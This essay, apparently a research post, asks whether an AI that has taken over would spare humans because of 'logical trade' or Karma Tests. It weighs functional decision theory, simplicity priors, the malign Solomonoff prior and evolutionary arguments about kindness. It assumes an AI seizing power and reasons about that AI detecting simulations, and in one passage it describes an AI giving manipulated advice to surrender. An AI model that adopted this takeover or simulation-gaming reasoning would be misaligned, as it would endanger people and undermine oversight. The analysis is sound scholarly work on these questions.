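In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would give the best results. This approach doesn't depend on proofs about the agent's act. They compare an agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too, though neither affects the other. So the agent should imagine the prediction changing along with its choice.

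A function always gives the same output on the same input, so all but one of the outputs the agent considers are logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any logical statement and returns the agent's beliefs about what else would be true if that statement were. For instance, it would give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operation, so they assume the agent already has a diagram of which facts, including mathematical ones, depend on which. To suppose something, the agent changes one fact in the diagram, ignores whatever had determined it, and recalculates everything that depends on it, leaving the rest unchanged.

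To apply this to L, an AI might draw a diagram with an arrow from L to who wins, and another from who wins to who can pay. The AI then changes L to false. The humans now win and have stars to spend, while their wishes, the laws of physics and the number of stars stay the same. No contradiction arises, because the AI never asks how L came to be false. The diagram also has arrows from the AI's own policy to the humans' prediction of it, and from that prediction to whether they pay, so it covers almost exactly what a trader would want to know.

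The result depends on which arrows someone chooses to draw in the diagram. If weak minds could control much cleverer ones, kings might have had less trouble with their ministers, and shareholders with their managers. The people who win where L is false would then have a different history and perhaps different wishes. A diagram with no arrow from L to human institutions leaves their history and wishes unchanged, but only because whoever drew it left the arrow out. Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and Levinstein and Soares likewise concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full statement of the theory needs logical counterfactuals that are not all trivially true.

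The comparison with calculators also depends on both of them using the same arithmetic, which they do when the predictor lives in the agent's own world. In logical trade, the humans who predict the AI live in a world with different mathematics, and the AI's decision procedure is itself mathematical. If the only difference is a distant digit of pi that the procedure never uses, they will predict correctly. If 2 + 2 is 5 there, a perfect copy of the AI's code might give a different answer when they run it, or no answer. The AI would then have no reason to think that its mercy in its own world matched anything they predicted.

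### What the critics say is missing

Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, objected that nobody has a good model for supposing impossible things. If the agent reasons from an impossible supposition as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction, it will conclude that the predictor's box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square.

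He also thought that the resulting beliefs would not be probabilities in the usual sense. Presumably the agent stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while it supposes some false statement F. The axioms imply not-F, so ordinary probability theory requires the agent to give not-F a probability of 1. But it has also given F a probability of 1, and the two should add up to 1. Logical induction offers a partial answer, because it allows an agent to be sure of some axioms without being sure of everything they imply, but it doesn't by itself provide the counterfactual the agent needs.

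Schwarz's remaining worry is the most relevant to trade. Suppose the theory recommends different acts in two problems. If we imagine it recommending something else in the first, does its recommendation in the second stay the same? An AI considering L similarly has to ask whether, if humans could have controlled their AI, every other species could have controlled its own. If they all could, the humans who would have traded for a star share the universe with many other species that kept control of their AIs, and those species may have claims on the same territory.

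A more recent essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, makes a stronger version of this objection. A predictor seldom runs an exact copy of the agent, so the theory needs to settle whether the predictor's slightly different program would also change its output if the agent's did. The essay argues that there is no fact about this, so the theory gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem. It also repeats an example from Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, in which a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when a normal one doesn't. Whether the two run the same algorithm seems to depend on what the minus sign means in the foreign country.

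Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered part of this. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. They also point out that their agent only needs to work out how a prediction would change if the agent's own output changed. This is a fair defence of their theory, but it helps less with logical trade, which also requires the AI to change a fact about how the whole world turned out.

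When the essay appeared on LessWrong, one commenter thought the foreign calculator posed no problem, since knowing what one calculator shows helps you work out what the other will show. An agent can similarly assume that its own code gives a certain output and deduce what it can about the predictor. This works while the agent doesn't yet know what it will do, though the 5-and-10 problem shows that the deductions can go wrong if they continue too long. Another commenter replied that ordinary causal diagrams are in much the same position, because the usual definitions of causation are rather circular. This seems right about foundations. In practice, though, researchers can test a causal diagram by changing something and seeing what happens, but nobody can run an experiment in which L has a different truth value.

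The most useful reply came from a commenter and concerned tests for prime numbers. A standard test uses a random check that every prime passes and that any composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. If a number passes ten independent checks, people conclude that it is almost certainly prime, because a composite number would have had at most about a one in a million chance of passing them all. When the number is prime, this reasoning includes a claim about what would have happened if that number were composite, which is logically impossible. People who choose encryption keys rely on such claims every day.

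The figure of one in a million comes from other numbers that are composite, since mathematicians have proved how often those pass the test. The impossible supposition therefore gets its content from a group of similar cases in which the same kind of thing is true. An AI can do something like this for a distant digit of pi, since about half of the digits are even. It could do so roughly for L by looking at other problems that appeared equally hard and that people later solved. No such group exists for 2 + 2 = 5, because there are no similar cases in which two and two make five.

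### Supposing something possible instead

Perhaps an agent can avoid the trouble that impossible suppositions cause by supposing something possible instead. Schwarz wondered why the agent doesn't just suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. Such agents are possible, so nothing strange follows. Jessica Taylor made a related proposal in 2020, in which the agent's source code varies with the policy it is considering. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered having the agent imagine that it runs a different function, but thought this gained nothing. The predictor has studied the function the agent really runs, so the agent must still imagine the predictor treating that function as if it had given a different output.

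Their reply is less convincing if the predictor looks at the agent afresh, since a predictor who studied a different agent would have predicted something different in the ordinary way. But even if the replacement works for the AI's own choice, because there are possible worlds with a more merciful AI, it doesn't work for L. If L is true, it is true in every possible world, and a world whose inhabitants merely believe that it is false is one of Lee's simulations.

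While the AI is still unsure of L, it can avoid impossible worlds by asking instead what it would expect to find if L turned out to be false. This is an ordinary conditional probability, like the probability of rain if the forecast is wrong. The AI doesn't need a list of what to hold fixed, because its probabilities already reflect its beliefs about the links between L, human history and human wishes.

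Bentham's Bulldog argues against building functional decision theory on such probabilities. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that your procedure takes one box would then be evidence that you lack the gene, but choosing one box wouldn't change your genes. This objection applies to the AI's reasoning about its own choice. It has less force when the AI is estimating what humans would want where L is false, because any correlation that helps predict them is useful.

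The substitute is limited because once the AI has proved L, the probability that L is false is zero, and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. The AI then has only the estimates it made while it was unsure. For a statement like 2 + 2 = 4, no such estimates exist, because nobody has been unsure of it for long enough to estimate who would live in a world where it was false.

### A full theory or a rough ranking

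A trader needs to identify some nearby worlds with different logic, estimate who would hold power in them and what those agents would reward, and have some reason to think those agents would predict its behavior correctly. It doesn't need to know what would follow from every false theorem. It can ignore more distant worlds as long as it has no more reason to expect rewards for mercy there than for harshness.

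Suppose the AI gives L a probability of one half, and the humans offer ten stars for one, as before. Let *s* be the share of the cases where L is false that the AI can make sense of, and suppose that the humans keep the bargain in all of those. In the others it expects nothing either way. The AI gains 10*s* stars with probability one half and loses one star with probability one half, so the deal is worth making if

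*s* > 1/10.

The AI can be completely lost in almost nine-tenths of the cases and still gain from the deal. If *s* is too small for that, the humans can raise their offer, just as they could when the AI doubted that they would pay.

A rough ranking is therefore enough for a deal over something like L, if the AI is willing to use one. The humans would need a similar ranking to predict the AI, because if L is false, the world where the AI won is the impossible one. The ranking doesn't extend to a world where 2 + 2 = 5. In that world, *s* is zero for every trader anyone can describe, so no offer, however large, can make up for it.

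## Whether simplicity can tell an agent what the other side wants

An AI that can make sense of a nearby world where L is false still has to guess what the people in charge there would reward. In the comments on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, Matolcsi treated this guess as the crucial question for any trade with agents one can't meet. He thought Lee might answer that "be kind to existing agents" is a fairly short statement. An AI that tries simple guesses first would then reach it early and set aside at least some fraction of the universe for it.

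Matolcsi didn't trust this answer where the partners' logic might differ from the AI's. It has problems even where the logic is the same.

### A wish measured in bits

The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it in a chosen programming language. A simplicity prior turns lengths into probabilities by giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964 as a general method of prediction. People often take it to support Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses (Sterkenburg, *Solomonoff Induction*, 2026).

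Now let each program describe one thing that the partners might want above all, and suppose the AI divides 10^22 stars among these wishes in proportion to their weights. A 30-bit wish gets

10^22 × 2^(−30) ≈ 9 × 10^12 stars,

which is ample for any number of human civilisations. An 80-bit wish gets less than one hundredth of a star. The share drops below a whole star between 73 and 74 bits.

It is hard to say which side of that line kindness falls on. The phrase "be kind to existing agents" has 26 characters, counting spaces. Ordinary computer text uses eight bits per character, so the phrase takes 208 bits, and the AI would set aside about 50 billionths of a gram of star for this wish. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a good reader of English needs only about one bit per letter, because the earlier letters make the next one easy to guess. At that rate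 the phrase takes 26 bits, and the AI would set aside about 150 trillion stars. The 26-bit figure assumes a reader who already knows English and what kindness is. A program that had to pick out kind acts without this knowledge could be far longer than 208 bits.

The opposite wish is also short. "Be cruel to existing agents" differs from the kind wish by one word, and "keep everything" is shorter than either. The AI's choice depends on how much more probable partners who reward mercy are than partners who reward harshness. If the harsh wish takes three bits more than the kind one, it has an eighth of the weight, which strongly favors mercy, but if it takes three bits fewer, it has eight times the weight, which favors harshness just as strongly. Lee expected few harsh partners for evolutionary reasons, which don't depend on the length of their wishes.

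### Why the AI would share

The argument also assumes that an AI which gives a wish some probability will give it some stars. A paperclip maximiser with linear values wouldn't do this. Suppose it is sure that a partner exists who will repay ten stars for every star spent on the partner's wish. Suppose it also thinks there is a 60% chance that the partner wants kindness and a 40% chance that the partner wants rocks left unbroken. A star spent on kindness then returns six stars on average and a star spent on rocks returns four, so the AI should spend everything on kindness. If the percentages were reversed, kindness would get nothing.

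An AI divides its resources between wishes only if the returns diminish. Let *x* be the share it devotes to a wish of probability *p*, and suppose it values what it gets in return by the logarithm of the amount. At the best division, moving a little from one wish to another gains nothing, so *p*/*x* must be the same for every wish. The shares therefore equal the probabilities, 60% and 40%. If the AI used the square root instead, the shares would be proportional to *p*², or about 69% and 31%. So the figure of nine trillion stars for a 30-bit wish depends on a particular kind of diminishing returns, which nobody has given a reason to expect in an AI that has seized power.

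Diminishing returns on the partner's side would work nearly as well. Matolcsi was thinking of weak agents who value each extra star less than the one before, and a partner who mainly wants such agents to survive might give almost the full reward for the first star. Even a linear AI would then buy many wishes separately, as long as each one's probability times its reward was greater than what the AI gave up for it. With a reward of a tenth of the AI's world, a 30-bit wish is worth up to about 9 × 10^(−11) of that world, or roughly 900 billion stars. The AI would spend one star on it, but not the billionth of the universe that Lee had hoped for.

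If sparing the weak also delays the AI by a year, a loss of one part in 100 million by Matolcsi's upper estimate, the wish can't be longer than 23 bits. All of this assumes the AI is certain that somebody is offering a reward. If it puts the chance at one in a million, that doubt uses up 20 bits, leaving three for the wish.

### The choice of language

The standard answer to the worry that description length depends on the programming language is the invariance theorem. For any two languages that can each run any computation, the description lengths of the same thing differ by at most a constant, which doesn't depend on the thing described. To see why, suppose an interpreter for the second language, written in the first, takes *c* bits. Any program in the second language will run in the first with the interpreter placed in front of it, so nothing needs more than *c* extra bits in the first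 language. The same argument works in the other direction.

The constant hardly matters for a large file, because a thousand bits are negligible in a file of eight billion. But a difference of 50 bits, about six characters of ordinary text, is enough to move a wish from 30 bits to 80, which cuts its share from nine trillion stars to less than a hundredth of one. Real differences can be much larger. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules, which people can specify in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes depending on the language. The gap between the shortest and longest is 720 bits, so a simplicity prior based on one language could give the game about 10^216 times as much weight as a prior based on another.

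Sterkenburg notes that the difference between a single object's description lengths in two languages can be "literally anything" if one chooses the languages after choosing the object. Someone can always design a language that expresses "be kind to existing agents" in one symbol, or one that does the same for "break no rocks". The theorem is more useful for a long series of observations. If two people fix their languages before the series begins, their description lengths per observation get closer as it grows. A predictor that starts with an odd language can also learn from its mistakes. An AI trading with impossible worlds never receives an observation from any of them, so it cannot correct the language it started with.

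Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's method works. One can define the same family of priors without mentioning the length of programs. These priors eventually predict well because they give some weight to every pattern that a computer could produce, and he doesn't see what Occam's razor adds to that explanation. The method's success is therefore little evidence that short statements about other people's wishes tend to be true.

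An AI trained on human writing would probably have a short code for kindness, which is somewhat reassuring for the humans near it. But it would have learned that code from those humans, so the code carries no information about people in a world with different logic.

### Rocks, octopuses and the unborn

Matolcsi asked whether rocks are agents, and whether the AI should preserve every rock in case its partners are crystal people who can't bear to see one broken. He wouldn't usually worry much about this, because "agent" seems a fairly natural concept that may even have a neat mathematical definition. But an AI that suspects somebody of distorting its logic can't count on its partners finding the concept natural. He also asked why the AI should keep existing agents alive instead of creating new ones.

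Lee answered that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents. If it didn't know whether the testers cared about humans, octopuses or insects, it could look after all three. He was right that there is enough room, as long as "existing" means alive now. A common estimate is that about 10^19 insects are alive on Earth, so 10^22 stars would be a thousand stars per insect.

Rocks are a harder case, because the only thing the AI could do for a rock is leave it alone, and the AI wants the matter. If it had to spare every rock, it would have nothing left to make paperclips from. Lee thought the AI could avoid this by giving only some weight to caring for rocks. It could leave the rocks on a few planets undisturbed, which would satisfy crystal people who want only a few planets preserved, but not those who care about every rock.

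There isn't room for every agent once the AI counts those who don't exist yet. If it takes *b* bits to tell one possible agent from all the others, there are 2^*b* possible agents. The 10^22 stars contain roughly 10^79 atoms, so once *b* reaches 263, there is less than one atom per agent. Those 263 bits hold about as much information as 33 characters of ordinary text, far too little to record the ways people differ.

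The AI could create only some of these beings, but it would then have to choose which, and the humans already alive would have no special claim to its kindness. A small program that does nothing but enjoy itself needs far fewer resources than a human, so an AI that wanted to be kind to as many agents as possible might reasonably replace the humans with such programs.

Simplicity makes this worse, because the word "existing" makes the wish longer. "Be kind to agents" is nine characters shorter than "Be kind to existing agents", so at one bit per character it gets 512 times the weight. The version with enough room for everyone is therefore less probable. A language with a short word for existing agents and a longer phrase for agents in general would reverse the order, so the result again depends on the language.

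### Partners who prefer longer statements

Matolcsi's own objection was that beings in a logically counterfactual world might give more value or probability to longer statements than to shorter ones. Ordinary mathematics places a limit on this. Suppose that each statement gives a partner's main wish in full, so that no two of them can both be true, and choose any positive number ε. If *n* statements each had a probability above ε, their probabilities would add up to more than *n*ε. The total can't be more than 1, so *n*ε < 1, which means

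*n* < 1/ε.

So fewer than 1/ε statements can have a probability above ε. For example, at most 999 can have a probability above one in a thousand.

Statements can be any length, so there are infinitely many of them. Only finitely many can have a probability above ε, so beyond some length none does. *A Proof of Occam's Razor* uses similar assumptions to conclude that probability goes to zero as complexity goes to infinity, in English as well as in programming languages. *Blunt razor* states more exactly that only finitely many hypotheses can be both more complex and more probable than a given one. This follows from the proof above when ε is set to the given hypothesis's probability, if that is above zero.

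So probability can't keep rising with length forever, but it can peak at any finite length. For example, a prior could divide all its probability equally among statements of exactly a million bits without breaking any rule of probability.

This already damages the argument for kindness. Suppose the partners find longer statements more probable than shorter ones up to a length of *M* bits, and every string of *M* bits is a statement. There are 2^*M* such strings, each more probable than the 30-bit wish for kindness, so the probability of that wish must be below 2^(−*M*). If *M* is 74, an AI that divided its stars in proportion to these probabilities would give kindness at most a little more than half a star. If *M* is 1,000, kindness gets less than an atom. The partners could think this way without unusual mathematics, and no theorem rules it out.

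Matolcsi seems to have meant something stronger, since he added that the total would still come to 1 "because math works differently". If he meant that probability keeps rising with length without end, the proof shows that no ordinary distribution can do this. Dropping the usual rule for adding infinitely many probabilities would allow infinitely many statements to have probability zero each and probability 1 together. But it wouldn't help here, because probabilities that start above zero and keep rising add up to more than 1 after a finite number of them. Matolcsi's partners would need a world where adding a finite list of fractions gives a different answer.

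That world is like the one where 2 + 2 = 5. The AI couldn't work out what anyone there would offer in return, so it had no prospect of trading with them. The milder possibility, a peak at some great length, threatens the deal more because it could be true of partners the AI can understand.

### Whose prior?

One could reply that the AI should use its own prior to guess its partners' wishes, however they would rank those wishes themselves, because the AI is the one making the decision. This seems right for a Karma Test, where the testers can see what the simulated AI does and don't need to predict its guesses.

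In pure logical trade, no one observes the AI. A partner offers something only if it predicts that the AI will grant its wish, which requires knowing how the AI ranks wishes. Suppose kindness takes 30 bits to describe in the AI's language, but the partner believes the AI uses a language in which it takes 80. The AI is prepared to give nine trillion stars, but the partner expects less than a hundredth of a star and offers nothing. If the AI foresees this, it has no reason to give anything either.

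The need for prediction also favors short wishes a little. A partner with a 500-bit wish can see that no AI is likely to guess it and probably won't make an offer, so the AI can concentrate on partners whose wishes are easier to guess. But the wish has to be easy for this particular AI to guess, and the partner has to know that it is, so each needs at least a rough idea of the other's language. Agents who share a world might get one by studying each other's origins, but here each would have to study a world that its own mathematics rules out.

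### A dispute with the logic held fixed

People can disagree about simplicity even when they share the same logic and physics, as Soares and Matolcsi did in 2024 when they discussed the simulated takeovers in the ordinary bargain. Matolcsi asked Soares to imagine two AIs, one real and one in a simulation. God tells both that they are the only AIs, and that if the simulated one gives up one planet, it will get ten in return. Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet.

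Soares thought that God's announcement hid the difficulty. Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is in a real branch of the universe. Soares put the probability that it is in a simulation at about

*p* · 2^(−*N*),

where *N* is now a number of bits. It measures the entropy of the distribution from which the simulators choose, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no choices it takes to arrive at this AI instead of some other plausible one. If *N* is 100, the simulators would have to run about 10^30 simulations to make up for the penalty, and they couldn't afford ten planets for each.

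Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as uncertain about reality. It notices that gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and that one of them has a particular name. It can't tell which of these details are likely in a real branch, so each is as surprising if the AI is real as if it is simulated, and the penalty cancels. If evolved life keeps control in half of all branches and runs two simulated takeovers in each of those, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. The AI should then assign a 2/3 chance to being simulated.

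Which of the two answers applies depends on what the AI can check. Suppose physics produces 2^100 histories equally often, but the simulators can't identify them and so choose from 2^140 histories that look equally plausible. Each real history then turns up in the simulations about a trillion times less often than it would if the simulators knew which histories were real. If the AI can confirm that its own history is among the real ones, it should divide its odds of being simulated by about a trillion. Otherwise, it should count all the takeovers, which gives 2/3.

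Soares compared the simulators' problem to a box of gas that began squeezed into one corner. Inventing an arrangement of the particles that looks right today is much easier than inventing one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards, and inventing the arrangement from ten minutes earlier instead hardly helps. He thought an AI could reasonably assume its orderly past was genuine without checking, because otherwise it would have to take seriously the possibility that it was a chance arrangement of particles. He admitted that this step was inelegant, and that nobody has a theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should reason.

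Another commenter argued from description length, and Soares largely agreed. A program that produces a real AI's observations has to generate the physical world and pick out a branch. For a simulated AI, the program must also find the simulation inside that branch, so simulated observers take longer to describe and deserve less weight. Matolcsi replied that the program for the real AI must also pick out the Earth, a time and a place, and that pointing to a planet with a computer on it needn't take any more bits than that. The simulators could also use a real planet instead of a computer. Soares accepted this for simulators who had only one possible simulation to run. But if they were choosing among 2^*N* possible simulations, he thought the program needed *N* more bits to specify which one.

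Each man was willing to bet $100 that judges would agree with him, and they didn't settle this part of their exchange. Wei Dai later made an argument similar to Matolcsi's, in a passage that Cole Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Dai imagined a civilisation that builds a trillion full-scale copies of another world. A program for one copy needs the laws of physics, the starting conditions of the builders' universe and a pointer to the copy, but not a description of the builders' technology, which develops as the program runs. The program is therefore about as long as one for the original world, and the trillion copies offset a further 40 bits.

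Matolcsi himself is uncomfortable with weighting observers this way. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he found it intuitive to give simple universes more weight than complicated ones, but "very wacky" to give a moment more weight because it is easier to locate within its universe. A friend who holds this view told him that our souls must have benefited greatly when humanity made the hottest object in the known universe, since anything that happened near it is easy for a program to locate. But an infinite universe contains infinitely many observers of every kind, so some weighting is needed, and Matolcsi had no better one to offer.

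Soares and Matolcsi argued at length without settling whether a factor of 2^*N* belonged in the calculation, even though they agreed on arithmetic and could question each other. An AI and its partner in an impossible world would have to settle such questions without communicating.

### When other agents control the simple guesses

A simplicity prior may also give outsiders a way to influence the AI. Paul Christiano argued this in a 2016 blog post, according to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, whose author never found the argument convincing. Xu explained the argument in more detail.

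Solomonoff's prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. A very short program can therefore run a universe for billions of years without penalty, and some of these universes will contain intelligent life. Xu guessed that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a version of the Game of Life that produces such beings, together with a rule for reading an output from it. An AI making an important decision might have a million bytes or more of knowledge. Any program that accounts for all of it will be long anyway, and including a universe full of people adds very little to the length.

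Suppose people in one of these universes work out that someone elsewhere relies on a simplicity prior. They can find out how programs read outputs from their universe, and arrange those outputs to match what the other person sees. Their universe then counts as a good predictor and gains weight. When an important decision arrives, they change the output to suit themselves. The plan doesn't make the program any longer, because nobody had to write it in. They can also concentrate on users whose programming language happens to give the manipulators' universe a short program. Xu thought such users might be between one in a million and one in a billion.

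In Matolcsi's version of the argument, humans ask an honest AI whether they would be happier in ten years if they fought some aliens or if they accepted the aliens' demands. The AI concludes that it is probably in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence decisions like this one. It estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values are, so its simulators probably side with the aliens and will make surrender look like a success. It therefore advises the humans to surrender. An AI that guessed its partners' wishes in the same way would serve whichever agents had most influence over its guesses, and those agents might not want it to be kind to weak ones.

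One objection is that the outsiders' influence would cancel out, because they all want different things. Xu replied that a universe's weight falls so quickly with its description length that a single simple universe might have most of the weight. Wyeth listed other obstacles. The outsiders' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have plenty of computing power. Its people have to care a great deal about influencing other worlds, and the AI has to be able to work out what they want. He compared the argument to "I think, therefore God exists", and guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. One reviewer of Xu's post thought the danger extends beyond Solomonoff's prior to any sufficiently powerful reasoner that looks for the simplest explanation of its own observations.

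Even if outsiders never interfere, Solomonoff's prior gives no weight to the partners that logical trade needs. It assigns weight to programs, and every program follows ordinary mathematics, so if L is true, no program can produce a world where L is false. An AI could still use description length to rank what an impossible partner might want, but it would first need another reason to give such a partner any weight.

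## Whether evolution can tell an agent what the other side wants

Simplicity priors are a poor guide to what partners want, but Lee also argued from evolution. In the comments on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, he considered one way that his advice to be kind to all weaker agents could go badly for humans. Some of those agents might want humans to be miserable more strongly than humans want to avoid misery. If the ruler added up everyone's wishes, theirs could outweigh ours.

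Lee thought such agents make for a good argument online but probably don't exist, because of convergent evolution. This is the tendency of separate species to develop similar features when they face similar problems, as birds and bats did with wings. If evolving minds face similar social problems, few of them should end up wanting others to suffer.

Lee admitted that some humans enjoy blood sports. But if an AI told people that it had spared them because it might be in a Karma Test, and asked how they wanted to use their vote, he doubted that they would use it against fish. Even if they did, he expected them to at least let the average fish-like creature have a happy life.

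Matolcsi answered that logically counterfactual beings "weren't necessarily born through evolution". He had no idea how to work out what such beings are like as a group, or what fraction of them enjoy torture.

Lee and Matolcsi were partly talking about different agents. Lee's voters live in the ruler's own world, where it can study and question them. Matolcsi meant the ruler's trading partners, who hold power elsewhere and decide what to reward. A ruler could be certain that no creature in its world enjoys torture and still know nothing about its partners. Lee's argument gives the ruler a reason for mercy only if it also covers those partners.

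### Rare but intense

Even if beings who want suffering are rare, they may want it very strongly. Suppose 99% of the agents whose wishes carry weight want the AI to leave humans alone, with intensity 1, and the other 1% want it to hurt them, with intensity 100. The sum is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

so an AI that follows the total will hurt the humans. More generally, if a share *s* of the agents want harm and want it *k* times as strongly, mercy wins only if

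*k* < (1 − *s*)/*s*.

For a share of 1% the limit is 99, and for one in a million it is just under a million.

The result changes if each agent gets one equal vote: the same agents then favour mercy by 0.98. Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that everyone who cooperates should pursue the same weighted sum of goals, with weights chosen so that each gains equally from the compromise. Under that rule, nobody gets more weight merely for having stronger feelings.

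A paperclip maximiser, however, cares about what its partners offer. Matolcsi thought people would readily give up one part in ten million of what they own. If 99 worlds did so, their combined offer would be about one part in 100,000 of a world, and a single world of torturers could easily outbid them. But people who enjoy others' suffering can create it at home, probably with fewer resources, and have no special interest in these particular humans. People who want the losers of some distant struggle to survive can get that only through trade. This is a reason to expect low bids for cruelty, though it doesn't apply to a partner with a grudge against humans or against weak creatures in general.

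### When natural selection favours helping

The best-known result on the evolution of kindness is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964. As Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, explains, saving a close relative can spread the genes behind the act, because the relative may carry them too. Natural selection favours helping if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is what helping costs the helper in fitness (roughly, surviving offspring), *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is usually one half, so giving up one offspring pays if the sibling gains more than two. If *r* is zero, helping never pays at any cost.

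Biologists disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. Van Veelen's *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) quotes published views ranging from the claim that it almost never holds to the claim that it is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection. The simple version is enough to show what kind of condition must be met for kindness to evolve.

Helping a stranger can also benefit the helper. If the stranger will return an equal favour with probability *p*, the helper gains on average when *pb* > *c*. The helper can also gain through reputation, since bystanders may later prefer to deal with someone they have seen helping. A comment under *the curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* adds that genes spread locally, so animals tend to meet others who behave as they do, and often meet them again. The commenter thought this was the main explanation of human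 niceness but wouldn't apply to a powerful AI, which did not grow up among us and has little reason to think its choices are correlated with ours.

The weak agents in Lee's argument aren't related to the ruler, can't repay it, and live in a world where nobody can reward it for a good reputation. A partner elsewhere would want the ruler to spare them only if the partner's kindness extends beyond the cases where it helped the partner's ancestors. Humans have some of this kindness. For example, people look after injured birds. But Hamilton's rule doesn't predict how far such feelings will extend in another species.

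### Harm that costs the one who does it

Evolutionary theory gives more support to Lee's claim that few beings want others to suffer. Biologists call an act spiteful if it lowers the fitness of both the actor and the victim. In Hamilton's rule this makes *c* positive and *b* negative, so selection can favour the act only if *r* is also negative.

Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, work out what a negative *r* means. Let *Q*₁ be the probability that the actor shares a gene with the victim, and *Q*₂ the probability that it shares the gene with the bystanders, who gain because they now have less competition. Then

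*r* = (*Q*₁ − *Q*₂)/(1 − *Q*₂).

If *Q*₁ is 1/4 and *Q*₂ is 1/2, then *r* is −1/2, and selection favours giving up one offspring only if the victim loses more than two. If the actor chooses victims at random, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are equal, so *r* is zero and spite can't evolve.

Patel and colleagues conclude that spite requires an ability to single out less related victims, and that earlier models of indiscriminate spite describe selfishness. One such model concerns animals that hold "super-territories", which are larger than they need, apparently to keep others out. In their version of the model, the best size is proportional to 1/*N* in a population of *N*. An animal with fewer rivals gets a larger share of the benefit when it reduces competition.

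Other models are less restrictive. In *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, individuals harm themselves by spoiling the environment for whoever comes later, without choosing their victims. This behaviour can evolve even in local populations of 50. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) show that behaviour that harms both the actor and others can also emerge when the pattern of who meets whom changes along with behaviour.

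Humans are an awkward case for Lee. According to *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, spiteful acts are rare in animals but "surprisingly common in humans". *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* suggests this is partly because people often believe that another person's gain is their own loss, so it seems worthwhile to give something up to hurt that person. But people direct this kind of spite at rivals, and helpless strangers in another world don't compete with anyone.

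Most harm in nature is selfish. A predator doesn't want its prey to suffer, and an AI that turns Earth into space probes needn't care what happens to the people on it. Rulers who evolved among predators and competitors may see nothing wrong with selfish harm, and so may not want to reward an AI for avoiding it.

### What sixty societies praise

If separate evolutionary histories tend to produce the same morals, humans at least should share some. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for shared morals in 60 societies. They started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour.

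The societies came from a standard random sample covering six regions of the world. The team searched an archive of ethnographies and found 3,460 relevant paragraphs from 603 sources. Two authors read them all and recorded whether people regarded each behaviour as good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed to contain relevant material, and the three then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement was moderate overall but poor for fairness, because the third coder had counted ordinary sharing as fairness.

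People considered the behaviour good in 961 of 962 observations. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid. In seven other paragraphs, people in the same society approved of respecting property.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval, out of 60 | An example from the coding instructions |
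|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 47 | Avenging a relative's death |
| Helping one's group | 44 | Going to war to defend it |
| Reciprocating | 43 | Seeking revenge for an injury |
| Being brave | 32 | Courage in battle |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | Obeying people higher in a hierarchy |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | Compromising instead of fighting |
| Respecting property | 54 | Not stealing, at least from one's own group |

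This is good evidence that some morals are very widespread, and the low figures may partly reflect what ethnographers happened to write down. But none of the seven behaviours is kindness to powerless outsiders, and several are compatible with killing them. In the game theory behind the study, one way to settle a dispute is for the weaker party to give way. Another is to divide the resource in proportion to bargaining power, which leaves nothing for a side that has none.

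Curry and colleagues often couldn't tell whether people were praising generosity towards relatives, friends or everyone, so they left out general sharing. They also recorded only whether people approved of a behaviour, not how strongly, and strength could decide the vote in Lee's scheme. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study, thought that morality includes more than cooperation. He guessed that punching a stranger in the face is considered wrong in every community, and noted that even young babies object to physical attacks. If he is right, there may be a basic rule against hurting people for no reason, which would help Lee more than any of the seven behaviours.

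People also extend their goodwill unevenly. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports that people favour their compatriots to a similar degree around the world. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that studies of coded ethnographies suffer from missing data and unrepresentative samples.

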